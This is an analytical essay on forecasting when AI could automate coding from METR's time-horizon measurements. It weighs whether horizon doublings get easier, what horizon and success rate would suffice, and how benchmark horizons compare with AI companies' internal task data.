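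Measurement error could also realistically change the horizon without changing the doubling time. If all of METR's horizons were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the slope of the trend would be the same. With d at 0.9, the milestone would come only one month later, compared with the five months already calculated for constant doublings. The insensitivity that titotal noticed is harmless here, since forecasters can at least measure the present horizon.

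The objection still holds in one respect. When d is well below 1, the date depends almost entirely on T and d, and hardly at all on the most solid number the forecast starts from. Forecasters can estimate T from data, within the limits already described, but the April model simply set d at 0.9. Shifting the curve keeps the inputs consistent with one another, but it gives no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.95, which moves the date in the worked case by 14 months, or over 1, which moves it by three years.

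### Switching the factor to 1

The AI Futures Model lets users set d, including to a value that makes the horizon grow exponentially in effective compute. Kokotajlo tried this when the AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast for the automated coder was 2034, five years later than with his preferred settings. Shortening the present doubling time to about four months, the faster rate seen since 2024, brought the forecast back to 2030, removing four of the five years of delay.

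Others found larger shifts. One user who set the factor to 1 on the model's website got 2042. In January 2026 METR called the model "highly sensitive" to how superexponential future growth will be, and said there is little data on the question. The latest date it gave for the first automated coder was 2050, which is not an upper bound because the model also accepts values above 1.

The dates 2034, 2042 and 2050 differ because the tests used different values for the other inputs, such as the required horizon. Those differences matter less when each doubling takes less time than the last, because the later doublings are quick however many are needed. Setting d to 1 keeps the doubling time constant, which removes the assumption that doublings speed up but makes the forecast more sensitive to the remaining assumptions.

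Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay the same when doubling times are held constant. He reasoned that a forecaster who stops expecting infinite horizons has changed what a long horizon means, and might reasonably change the horizon required for automated coding too. The late dates are best read as the result of combining constant doubling times with a threshold chosen by someone who expected those times to shrink.

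In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin down d, and left it out of METR's simpler model. That model's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. It doesn't use horizons at all and forecasts a different milestone, so it can't show that d is 1. But it does show that a forecast can land in the early 2030s without assuming that doublings get easier.

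By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had listed disagreement over how superexponential the trend is among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. It added two other ways to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters expect coding uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but they think this matters much less to the date than superexponential growth in time horizons does.

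## What evidence is there that doublings get easier?

METR's data fit constant doubling times about as well as shrinking ones, so the case for a doubling difficulty factor below 1 rests mainly on two conceptual arguments. Neither relies on AI speeding up AI research. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* uses "inherently superexponential" for this narrower claim that time horizons would at some point outgrow an exponential even without much automation of research.

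### The infinite-horizon argument

The first argument, from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, is that if anyone ever builds an AI that can complete every task human experts can, the horizon must outgrow an exponential before then. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches in a finite time.

This argument does not establish when the bend begins. The horizon could double every 4.5 months until it reached a million working years, and only then shoot up. Growing from 15 minutes to a million working years takes 33 doublings, which at that rate would last until mid-2037. The bend would then come too late to affect a forecast that requires a horizon of only ten years. One commenter on METR's paper similarly argued in 2025 that an infinite horizon is an extra milestone beyond the one the forecaster already cared about, so it gives no reason to predict an earlier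 date. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until very late, but its forecasters think such an abrupt change is unlikely and expect the bend to show earlier.

In April 2025, the forecasters were unsure whether horizons would ever become infinite. They noted in their original forecast that METR grades AIs on their absolute success rate, not on whether they beat humans. If that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 80%, so the 80% horizon is finite. METR's human testers also succeeded less often on longer tasks.

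Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, made this objection in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* after GPT-5 came out. He argued that any complex system has some small chance of error, which accumulates. If an AI completes 99% of million-year tasks, it would complete ten in a row 90% of the time, and 23 in a row only 79% of the time. Its 80% horizon would then be about 22 million years, which is enormous but finite. A real ten-million-year project would probably be harder than ten separate million-year tasks, because someone has to combine the parts.

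Lifland told Hilton that this was the main reason to doubt an infinite horizon, but by December 2025 thought an infinite horizon more likely than not, partly because of a stricter definition of success. Under that definition, an AI must finish a task as quickly as the typical human who does such work, and use no more than a proportionate share of computing power. The AI therefore gets more time and computing power for longer tasks, which could make them easier if it plans better than people do.

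Lifland also imagined human programmers running 100 times faster. If they could make 100 attempts at a task and recognise a success, they would succeed 80% of the time even if each attempt had only a 1.6% chance. If they ran a million times faster, each attempt would need only about a 1.6 in a million chance. The calculation makes very long horizons plausible, but it assumes that attempts fail independently. A programmer who lacks a necessary idea may fail every time for the same reason.

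If a superhuman AI's horizon is finite but enormous, the AI Futures Project still has a weaker argument, which is that exponential growth would take too long to reach it. Constant 4.5-month doublings would reach a horizon of a million years in 2037, so this argument only affects forecasters who expect vastly superhuman AI before then.

### Human time as the yardstick

Much of the disagreement is about what a horizon measures. METR defines it relative to humans, while many critics treat it as intrinsic to the task, such as the number of steps. On an intrinsic scale there is always a harder task, so an infinite horizon makes little sense.

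Suppose we measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them. That time would have risen steadily for decades and then become infinite soon after programs overtook the best players, because no amount of thinking would have been enough. Ratings based on games between programs show no such jump, because they don't measure programs against humans.

The AI Futures Project uses the human-relative definition because nobody has proposed a precise intrinsic one, and because METR's data are based on how long tasks take humans. By contrast, its forecasters' best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is equivalent to constant doublings. So they expect doublings of task length to get easier because of how human time relates to difficulty, not because AI progress in general needs less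 and less compute.

Human time also becomes a poor guide to difficulty for very long tasks, because METR averages only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but calling it a seven-year task understates its difficulty, because many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, the host, Daniel Filan, gives a similar example. If only one person in 10,000 can do certain tasks, but that person needs an hour, an AI that completes 30% of them has a 50% horizon below one hour, despite being far better at them than almost everyone. Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time a typical person for the job would take to finish it, however long that is. This would assign much longer times to hard problems, so the horizon at which an AI matches people depends on which definition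 is used, and METR's existing tasks are too short to test that choice.

### A prediction about success curves

The infinite-horizon argument does make one prediction that researchers can check today. In METR's logistic curve, the horizon h in minutes depends on the slope β and on a, the logarithm of the odds of success on a one-minute task:

h = e^(a/β)

If a stays the same and β halves, the horizon is squared. A 60-minute horizon would become 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, and halving β again would raise it to 108 working years. The horizon becomes infinite only if β falls to zero, meaning that success no longer depends on task length. Lifland predicted in the AXRP interview that the curves would flatten in this way, but said this did not seem to be happening yet.

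The published fits also give little sign that newer AIs have much flatter curves. When Hilton ran METR's code on 14 models, the slope β was 0.71 for GPT-2, 0.94 for GPT-3, 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.74 for OpenAI's o1, with no clear trend. More recently, Drew Nguyen and Fithian compared fits that gave each of 26 AIs its own slope with fits that gave them all the same one. The common slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, which would be surprising if newer AIs had much flatter curves. Claude Opus 4.6 does have an unusually flat curve, but partly because it failed some very easy tasks, which is not the kind of flattening Lifland had in mind.

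Comparing Claude with METR's human testers gives a more striking result, but one that deserves less weight. The testers' success curve has a slope of 0.56. On Hilton's numbers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely to succeed than the testers on tasks of up to about 34 minutes, where the two curves cross. The crossing point becomes extremely large as the difference between the slopes approaches zero. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope had been 0.63, the curves would have crossed at about six billion minutes. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a crossing point of this kind for a later model. This is good evidence that Claude's success now falls with task length about as slowly as the testers' did, but the figure itself comes from extending two nearly parallel lines far beyond any task that METR has.

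### The skills argument

The other argument is that very long tasks mostly reuse the same skills. People who work on a project for months repeatedly divide the work into parts, attempt one, check the result, and then either move on or revise the plan. Lifland uses the term long-horizon agency for planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes a small improvement in skills that the AI already uses throughout. Lifland therefore expects the later doubling to need less effective compute.

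Kokotajlo made a similar argument about skills when METR's paper came out. He argued that humans have a finite number of skills that AIs lack, and that each starts to matter at some task length. AIs need many of these skills to get from six-minute tasks to hour-long ones, but few to get from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. If AIs acquire the missing skills at a steady rate, the horizon doubles faster and faster.

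Whether doublings get easier can depend on how AIs improve at repairing their errors. The philosopher Toby Ord has modelled a long task as a chain of short steps, each with the same chance of failure. If that chance is 1%, an AI gets through 69 steps half the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it gets through 138. If the share it repairs then rises by ten percentage points a year, to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the number of steps rises to 173, 231, 346 and 693. Each increase is proportionally larger than the last, and the number becomes infinite once the AI repairs every error. If the share of errors it misses instead halves each year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the number of steps doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

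Better error correction lengthens the horizon in both cases. Doublings get easier only if the last few errors are about as easy to eliminate as the first, and neither side has measured whether they are.

Hilton doubts that there is a general skill that lets people do projects of any length. Hilton thinks a project of ten million person-years could be much harder than ten projects of one million, because someone must combine ten very intricate results. Hilton compares the argument that doublings get easier to claiming that a chess program needs fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500.

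Lifland rejected the comparison because a rating of 3400 is far above any human's, whereas an AI that can do million-year tasks is roughly as good as a top human who never stops working. An AI that can do ten-million-year tasks would be only slightly better. This reply is persuasive for tasks that long, but the forecasts depend on progress from tasks of a few days to tasks of a few years, where new difficulties such as changing requirements or coordinating many parts of a system could still appear.

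The critics also give a reason to expect a constant doubling time. An AI in training finds out whether it succeeded only when the task ends. If tasks are twice as long, it gets that feedback half as often, so Hilton expects training to take about twice as much compute. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. In the June 2025 critique, titotal added that training data contain many more worked examples and tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Both points concern how AIs learn, whereas Lifland's example of what changes between a one-month and a four-month project draws on experience as a human programmer. Tasks that share skills for people may not do so for systems that learn differently.

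### How the forecasters arrived at 0.92

The April 2025 model used a d of 0.9 because, as Lifland later said, it seemed roughly reasonable. For the AI Futures Model, Lifland tried to be more systematic by estimating how hard various increases in horizon would be, without knowing what value of d his estimates implied.

Lifland's comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. With 40-hour weeks, the weeks step starts 5.3 doublings later, and 0.93 to the power of 5.3 is 0.68, so Lifland had in effect judged that the weeks step would take about two thirds as much effort as the hours step. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied a d of about 0.7, so the years step would take between a seventh and an eighth as much effort as the weeks step.

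These answers imply that doublings get slightly easier until the horizon reaches a few weeks and much easier after that, so d is not constant. Applied to the worked case, with d at 0.93 until the horizon reaches a working week and 0.7 from then on, they give a superhuman coder in early 2028, about seven months earlier than a constant d of 0.92.

Lifland nevertheless adopted a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits the past poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. The number still rests mainly on one person's sense of how hard programming projects are. Blinding prevented Lifland from choosing answers to produce a particular date, but it could not make that intuition more accurate.

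By August 2026, Lifland put the chance of superexponential growth at 90%, with 10% for exponential or slower. This is less one-sided than it sounds, because the 90% includes values of d such as 0.99, which in the worked case makes the date only five months earlier than constant doublings would. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend they can extrapolate.

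### Different curves through the same points

In the 2025 critique, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points to test whether past data could replace these intuitions. One used the AI Futures Project's formula, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. The other also grew faster than an exponential but never became infinite. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fit the data almost equally well. Extended to 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

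A backcast tests a forecasting model by running it backwards to check whether it reproduces past data. When titotal did this with the April 2025 model, the version with shrinking doubling times fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and the version with constant doubling times fitted reasonably well. After the AI Futures Project corrected an error in how the model's code handled AI's help with research, the shrinking version fitted well, and the constant version did much worse on the three earliest points.

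The error explains the reversal. In the original code, the research speedup fell below 1 for past years, to about 0.6 in 2022, so simulated progress was slower than it would have been without any AI. This stretched a 4.5-month doubling time to about 7.5 months, close to the trend METR had found for those years, so the constant version matched the old data by accident. The project also attributes much of the corrected version's good fit to luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication.

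A simpler backcast, without any research speedup, shows how little the fit can establish. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, came out 72 months later, in February 2025. The backcast assumes that the next doubling takes 4.5 months and that each earlier doubling took 1/d times as long as the one after it. The table shows how long the rise from GPT-2's horizon to one hour should have taken, for two plausible values of GPT-2's horizon.

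| d | From 3 seconds to 1 hour | From half a second to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 months | 58 months |
| 0.95 | 62 months | 84 months |
| 0.92 | 75 months | 107 months |
| 0.9 | 87 months | 128 months |
| 0.7 | 46 years | 119 years |

The last row shows why Lifland could not use 0.7 throughout. Among the milder values, the best fit is about 0.93 if GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was three seconds and 0.97 if it was half a second. In the worked case, the superhuman coder arrives in late 2028 with the first value and early 2030 with the second. The difference in GPT-2's horizon therefore moves this forecast by more than a year, though it hardly affects METR's straight-line forecast. Horizons that double every seven months would also grow from three seconds to one hour in 72 months, so the result depends on how fast the forecaster thinks horizons are doubling now.

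The AI Futures Project gives the earliest models little weight because their horizons come from a separate set of very short tasks. Discounting them is reasonable, but it also removes most of the apparent evidence that doubling times are getting shorter, because that evidence is the contrast between slow early progress and fast recent progress.

Results since March 2025 also fit both a constant doubling time and a shrinking one. The best 50% horizon rose from about an hour to about a working week by autumn 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in roughly 20 months. Either every doubling took 3.8 months, or the first took 4.5 months and each later one took 0.92 times as long as the one before (d = 0.92). In the shrinking case, the current doubling would take only 2.9 months. Even so, the two forecasts would not differ by a factor of two, the usual error on a single model's horizon, until about August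 2027.

Some analysts have claimed that the data favour a curve with an infinite horizon. The LessWrong post *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* replies to one such claim and attributes it to a serious error in the analysis.

### Temporary boost or lasting bend

Hilton argued that forecasters should give no more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Like *METR Time Horizons*, Hilton attributed the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 to a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. Other boosts may follow, but the shape of this one is not evidence of how often they will occur. Hilton therefore proposed extending a plain exponential, using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five.

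Lifland mostly agreed about the data and replied that the case for easier doublings had always been mainly conceptual. He and Hilton therefore disagree much more about the skills argument than about METR's chart. Hilton also expects growth to become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but that is a separate mechanism from d.

In autumn 2026 Hilton raised a possible counterexample from mathematics. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had noticed that the time human mathematicians need for the problems AI can solve was growing about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It had risen from seconds for school arithmetic to a minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve problems of about 15 hours in 2026 and perhaps a Millennium Prize Problem, one of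 seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, in 2028, but AI solved one in 2026.

If such a problem is conservatively counted as 2,000 hours of work, task length doubled about ten times from 100 minutes in little more than a year, or roughly once every six weeks. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming this would be substantial evidence against the case for constant doublings, particularly the assumption that human time and the amount of training an AI needs grow together.

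The comparison has several weaknesses. A horizon requires a stated success rate, and one solved problem does not show that AI can solve half of all problems that hard. People hear about the problems AI solves but not the ones it fails on, and companies may use far more computing power on a famous problem than on an olympiad question. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability showed no clear acceleration over the period, though Hilton pointed out that the index might not show one even if human-relative horizons had accelerated. Mathematics is now the best place to look for easier doublings, but nobody has yet done the study Hilton asked for.

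### Four trajectories in a Bayesian reanalysis

The most systematic test of whether doublings get easier in METR's data is Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss used item response theory, the kind of statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to give each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty score. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time; a quadratic and a power law, both of which accelerated; and an S-curve, which levels off.

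All four fitted about equally well on a standard measure of how accurately a model predicts results left out of the fit. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ widely:

| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
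| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years. The dates from the other three curve shapes differ by up to ten months for the one-month horizon and 31 months for the 125-year horizon. For an 80% success rate on a randomly chosen task, the gap at 125 years widens to almost four years, from December 2030 to August 2034.

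Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at some date. The Bayesian analysis started with an assumed range for that date, which informative data would have narrowed, but the range hardly changed. Any date for an infinite horizon estimated from these data therefore mostly reflects the starting assumption.

The power law allowed for slowing growth, but the data did not support it. This weakens the case for a d above 1 over the measured range, although doublings could still get harder later. A METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out models from before the current task suite, and suggested that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes again fitted about equally well. The intervals are too narrow because Moss had to treat METR's human times as exact.

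Small corrections to recent models' horizons affect the shape of the curve more than its average slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, but it affects the few models that would show whether the growth rate has begun to change.

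### Are doublings equal steps?

The discussion so far assumes that we can compare how hard a doubling is at different task lengths. The main evidence against this is that Nguyen and Fithian's curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes humans is flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

So doublings were unusually easy over one measured stretch, then became harder. From 30 minutes up to METR's longest tasks, each doubling has added roughly the same difficulty. Neither pattern matches a constant d of 0.92. If the skills argument already applied strongly at these lengths, the curve should flatten towards the long end, and it does not. This is only mild evidence against Lifland's view, because he expects doublings to get easier mostly at horizons of weeks to months. Equal steps in difficulty may also take less and less effective compute, but the analysis did not cover this.

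Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for longer tasks, and it may level off or rise steeply at other points beyond 30 hours. If it levelled off between a week and a year, METR's chart would look much like the superexponential growth that the AI Futures Project expects. But that flat stretch could end as the earlier one did, and doublings would then be as hard as before.

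Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that counting doublings is itself a choice of scale. If each extra minute of horizon were an equal step in capability, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. Few people believe that, so forecasters count doublings instead. According to one METR researcher, the exponential trend arises because the suite's tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of length, while AIs' raw scores on them improve at a roughly steady rate.

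Forecasters could avoid the problem by extrapolating the ability scores directly. Nguyen and Fithian found that these scores, suitably rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of AI ability than of task length. That supports using the chart to judge how fast AI is improving, but forecasters still have to convert ability into task length, and nobody has the data to do that for tasks that take months or years.

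## How long a horizon is enough to automate coding?

Lifland and Jurkovic started their April 2025 forecast from the same horizon and used the same doubling time, but their central estimates of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80. Lifland's was an 80% horizon of 10 years of working time, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, or 250 hours.

A factor of 80 is 6.3 doublings, which take about 28 months at a constant 4.5 months each. The table shows when the worked case reaches the centre and the two ends of each forecaster's 80% interval. The last column uses the AI Futures Project's later median for d, 0.92.

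| Required 80% horizon | Estimate | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Jurkovic, low end | 6.0 | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| 1 month | Lifland, low end | 9.4 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2027 |
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic, central | 10.0 | end of 2028 | late 2027 |
| 2 years | Jurkovic, high end | 14.0 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| 10 years | Lifland, central | 16.3 | spring 2031 | autumn 2028 |
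| 1,200 years | Lifland, high end | 23.2 | late 2033 | spring 2029 |

The dates span more than six years if the doubling time is constant, but little more than two if d is 0.92. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one, as Kokotajlo did in 2026, removes only 1.6 doublings.

The disagreement still shifts a forecast that starts today by about two years. The best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week in autumn 2026, which would put their 80% horizon near eight hours if it is one-fifth as long, as usual. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models would reach Jurkovic's threshold in spring 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2030.

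### From real work to test tasks

Lifland first estimated that a horizon of six months would be enough on the coding that AI companies actually do, with task length measured by how long the best engineers would take if strongly motivated. The 80% interval ran from one week to 12 years. Lifland then converted the estimate into a horizon on an extended version of METR's suite, timed in METR's usual way, and got 10 years.

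The conversion multiplies the horizon by 20, which is 4.3 doublings, or 19 months in the worked case. Without it, Lifland's figure would be two doublings above Jurkovic's. So the gap between their figures comes mostly from how much easier Lifland thinks test tasks are than real ones, and less from how long a project the AI has to handle.

The conversion depends partly on who sets the times. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers. The testers also lack the context that maintainers have, and in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If the same ratio held, a project that takes an experienced employee six months would count as 2.5 to 9 years on METR's scale, and missing context alone would explain most of Lifland's factor of 20.

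But that ratio probably shrinks as projects get longer. A newcomer who needs two weeks to learn a codebase is much slower on a one-hour fix but hardly slower on a six-month project. Other choices about timing matter less. For instance, using the arithmetic mean of the testers' times instead of the geometric mean would have lengthened METR's tasks by about 25%, or a third of a doubling.

The rest of the conversion depends on how METR's tasks differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. METR points out that AI companies can train models on anything a program can score, so it is hard to build a test of this kind that does not overstate performance on real work.

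Lifland and Jurkovic quantify these differences in their companion model, benchmarks-and-gaps. One stage of the model is an AI that can do one-month software projects that have clear instructions and ready-made tests and change at most 10,000 lines of code. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to overcome each further difficulty. The last column of the table combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

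| Added difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| A vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total months | 17.6 | 10.6 | 48.4 |
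| Equivalent increase in horizon, at 4.5 months per doubling | 15× | 5× | about 1,700× |

The totals are sums of medians, which makes them somewhat too low because the ranges have long upper tails. Lifland's 15-fold increase is roughly consistent with the factor of 20 in the other model. But the forecasters say most of these gaps were estimated much less rigorously than the horizon itself, and FutureSearch's estimates differ widely from theirs. Applied to a one-month starting point, FutureSearch's estimates imply a required horizon of about 140 years.

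It is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR says neither reading is right or wrong, because its suite has no tasks in which the AI goes back and forth with a person. METR's tasks also don't involve colleagues, unlike most projects that take people months.

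### How often must the AI succeed?

A required horizon also needs a success rate, and the choice can move the date as much as the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic does. The formula for the 80% horizon extends to any success rate p, with h as the 50% horizon and β as the slope:

horizon at success rate p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

With β at 0.86, the value that gives the fivefold ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours and a 90% horizon of about three. Its 98% horizon is 26 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 11. Requiring a ten-year horizon at 98% reliability instead of 80% would add 4.2 doublings, or 19 months, to the worked case.

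METR thinks some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are serious and hard to spot. For example, a subtle error in a training run can waste weeks of computing time before anybody notices. When failures are obvious, such as a program crashing on its first test, a much lower success rate may be enough, because the company can simply run the agent again. AI companies have plenty of both kinds of work.

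Nobody can measure horizons at such high success rates with the current tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but the whole suite has 228. And if design errors made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 99%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The figures of 26 and 11 minutes above are only a rough guide, because they come from extending a curve that mostly reflects success rates nearer 50%.

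A longer horizon does not reduce human work proportionally. METR expects that when an AI needs half as many interventions, the remaining failures will be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Comparing AI with the people who took the test

METR's human testers would do badly by the same standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that reanalyses METR's data, uses the testers' success curve to put their chance of success on a 16-hour task at 22%. With the slope of 0.56 that Hilton's figures give for the testers, this implies a 50% horizon of about 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of about eight minutes. Their 80% horizon is 17 doublings short of Lifland's ten years.

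People do finish software projects that take years, so these figures are poor evidence of what engineers can do. The testers had weak incentives to persist with long tasks, and METR found that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. METR therefore leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths. This makes the comparison uneven, because an AI has to reach a fixed success rate on tasks whose length is based only on the people who succeeded.

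*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to compare AIs with the testers' actual success rate at each length. The horizon then becomes the length at which the AI's success curve crosses the testers'. If a and β describe the AI's curve, and a′ and β′ the testers', that length is

crossing point in minutes = e^((a − a′)/(β − β′))

GPT-5 beats the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. Across the models in the post, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. With this approach, forecasters also don't have to choose how many years the horizon must reach, because an AI reaches human level when it beats people at every task length.

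The answer depends on how hard the human testers tried on the tasks. The post projects that AI would beat them at every task length in September 2026. If better-motivated people would have completed 50% of the 16-hour tasks, the date moves to December 2026, and if they would have completed 80%, it moves to April 2027. These dates fall within eight months of each other mainly because the projection uses a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The post's statistical support for that curve is sensitive to which models the fit includes. Extending only the slope of the AIs' success curves gives a date of about 2029.

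The horizons themselves are far more sensitive. If the testers' success on one-minute tasks stays the same, as the post assumes, but their success on longer tasks rises enough that they can do half of the 16-hour ones, GPT-5's human-relative horizon falls from 4.5 hours to about 25 minutes on the published figures. If they can do 80% of the 16-hour tasks, it falls to under ten minutes. Because the horizon can change almost thirtyfold with the testers' motivation, measuring it requires much better human data than METR has.

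According to an addendum to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the testers' slope, yet AI companies still employ software engineers. Matching METR's testers is evidently not enough to automate coding, and a forecaster who wants to compare AI with human engineers would have to time those engineers on work they know.

### Much longer horizons on work that is easy to check

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that METR's suite understates what AI can do on certain long projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that the public models of March 2026 had 50% horizons of between a month and several years. The estimate covers only software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected horizons on these tasks to be four times those on METR's suite, but estimated that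 they were about 20 times as long. The horizon is much shorter at a 90% success rate.

This is because an agent can write many tests and then keep changing its program until they pass. Bad decisions waste time but rarely ruin the project. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, with an hour or two of initial guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task, where success depended on finding good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

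By contrast, Greenblatt estimates that horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies are half to a third as long as on METR's suite. The same AI would therefore have horizons 40 to 60 times as long on one kind of software task as on another. That difference is five to six doublings, nearly as many as separate Lifland's estimate from Jurkovic's, and it doesn't depend on any disagreement about how capable the AI is.

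AI research at these companies is mostly work that is hard to check. Redwood Research counts well-specified internal tools and optimised versions of a known design among the easily checked tasks. Full-scale training runs are harder to check because finding out whether a change worked can take an expensive experiment. A company might therefore automate much of its programming years before it could do without its programmers.

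### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

In 2026 AI companies began to publish success rates for the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on work inside the company, found that agents' success rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once.

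OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of its figures for tasks that agents completed without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the midpoints of these two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% ones because they lie well below the shortest tasks in the table.

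Naam concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Comparing the same models at the 80% level, Naam gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The Google figure comes from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The AI 2027 scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

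Naam's internal figure of 12 minutes is reasonably plausible, since it is close to the 16 minutes that OpenAI's October success rates imply. The ratio of 33 then implies an 80% benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours. That is plausible too, because a model with that horizon would normally have a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, close to the working week that METR measured. The doubts about Naam's larger ratios of 133 and 177, which depend on a longer converted horizon, therefore apply much less to the ratios of 33 and 41.

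The slow growth is a weaker finding, because it depends on the success rate required. At 50%, OpenAI's figures show agents improving nearly as fast as they do on the benchmark. Either agents are getting better at hard tasks while still failing many easy ones, or something other than ability keeps their success rate on short tasks below 80%.

### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

Most of the differences between the companies' data and METR's make the gap look larger than it is. METR timed people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a human. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they are much shorter than the times METR's testers would need. The 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times would then account for most of a 33-fold gap.

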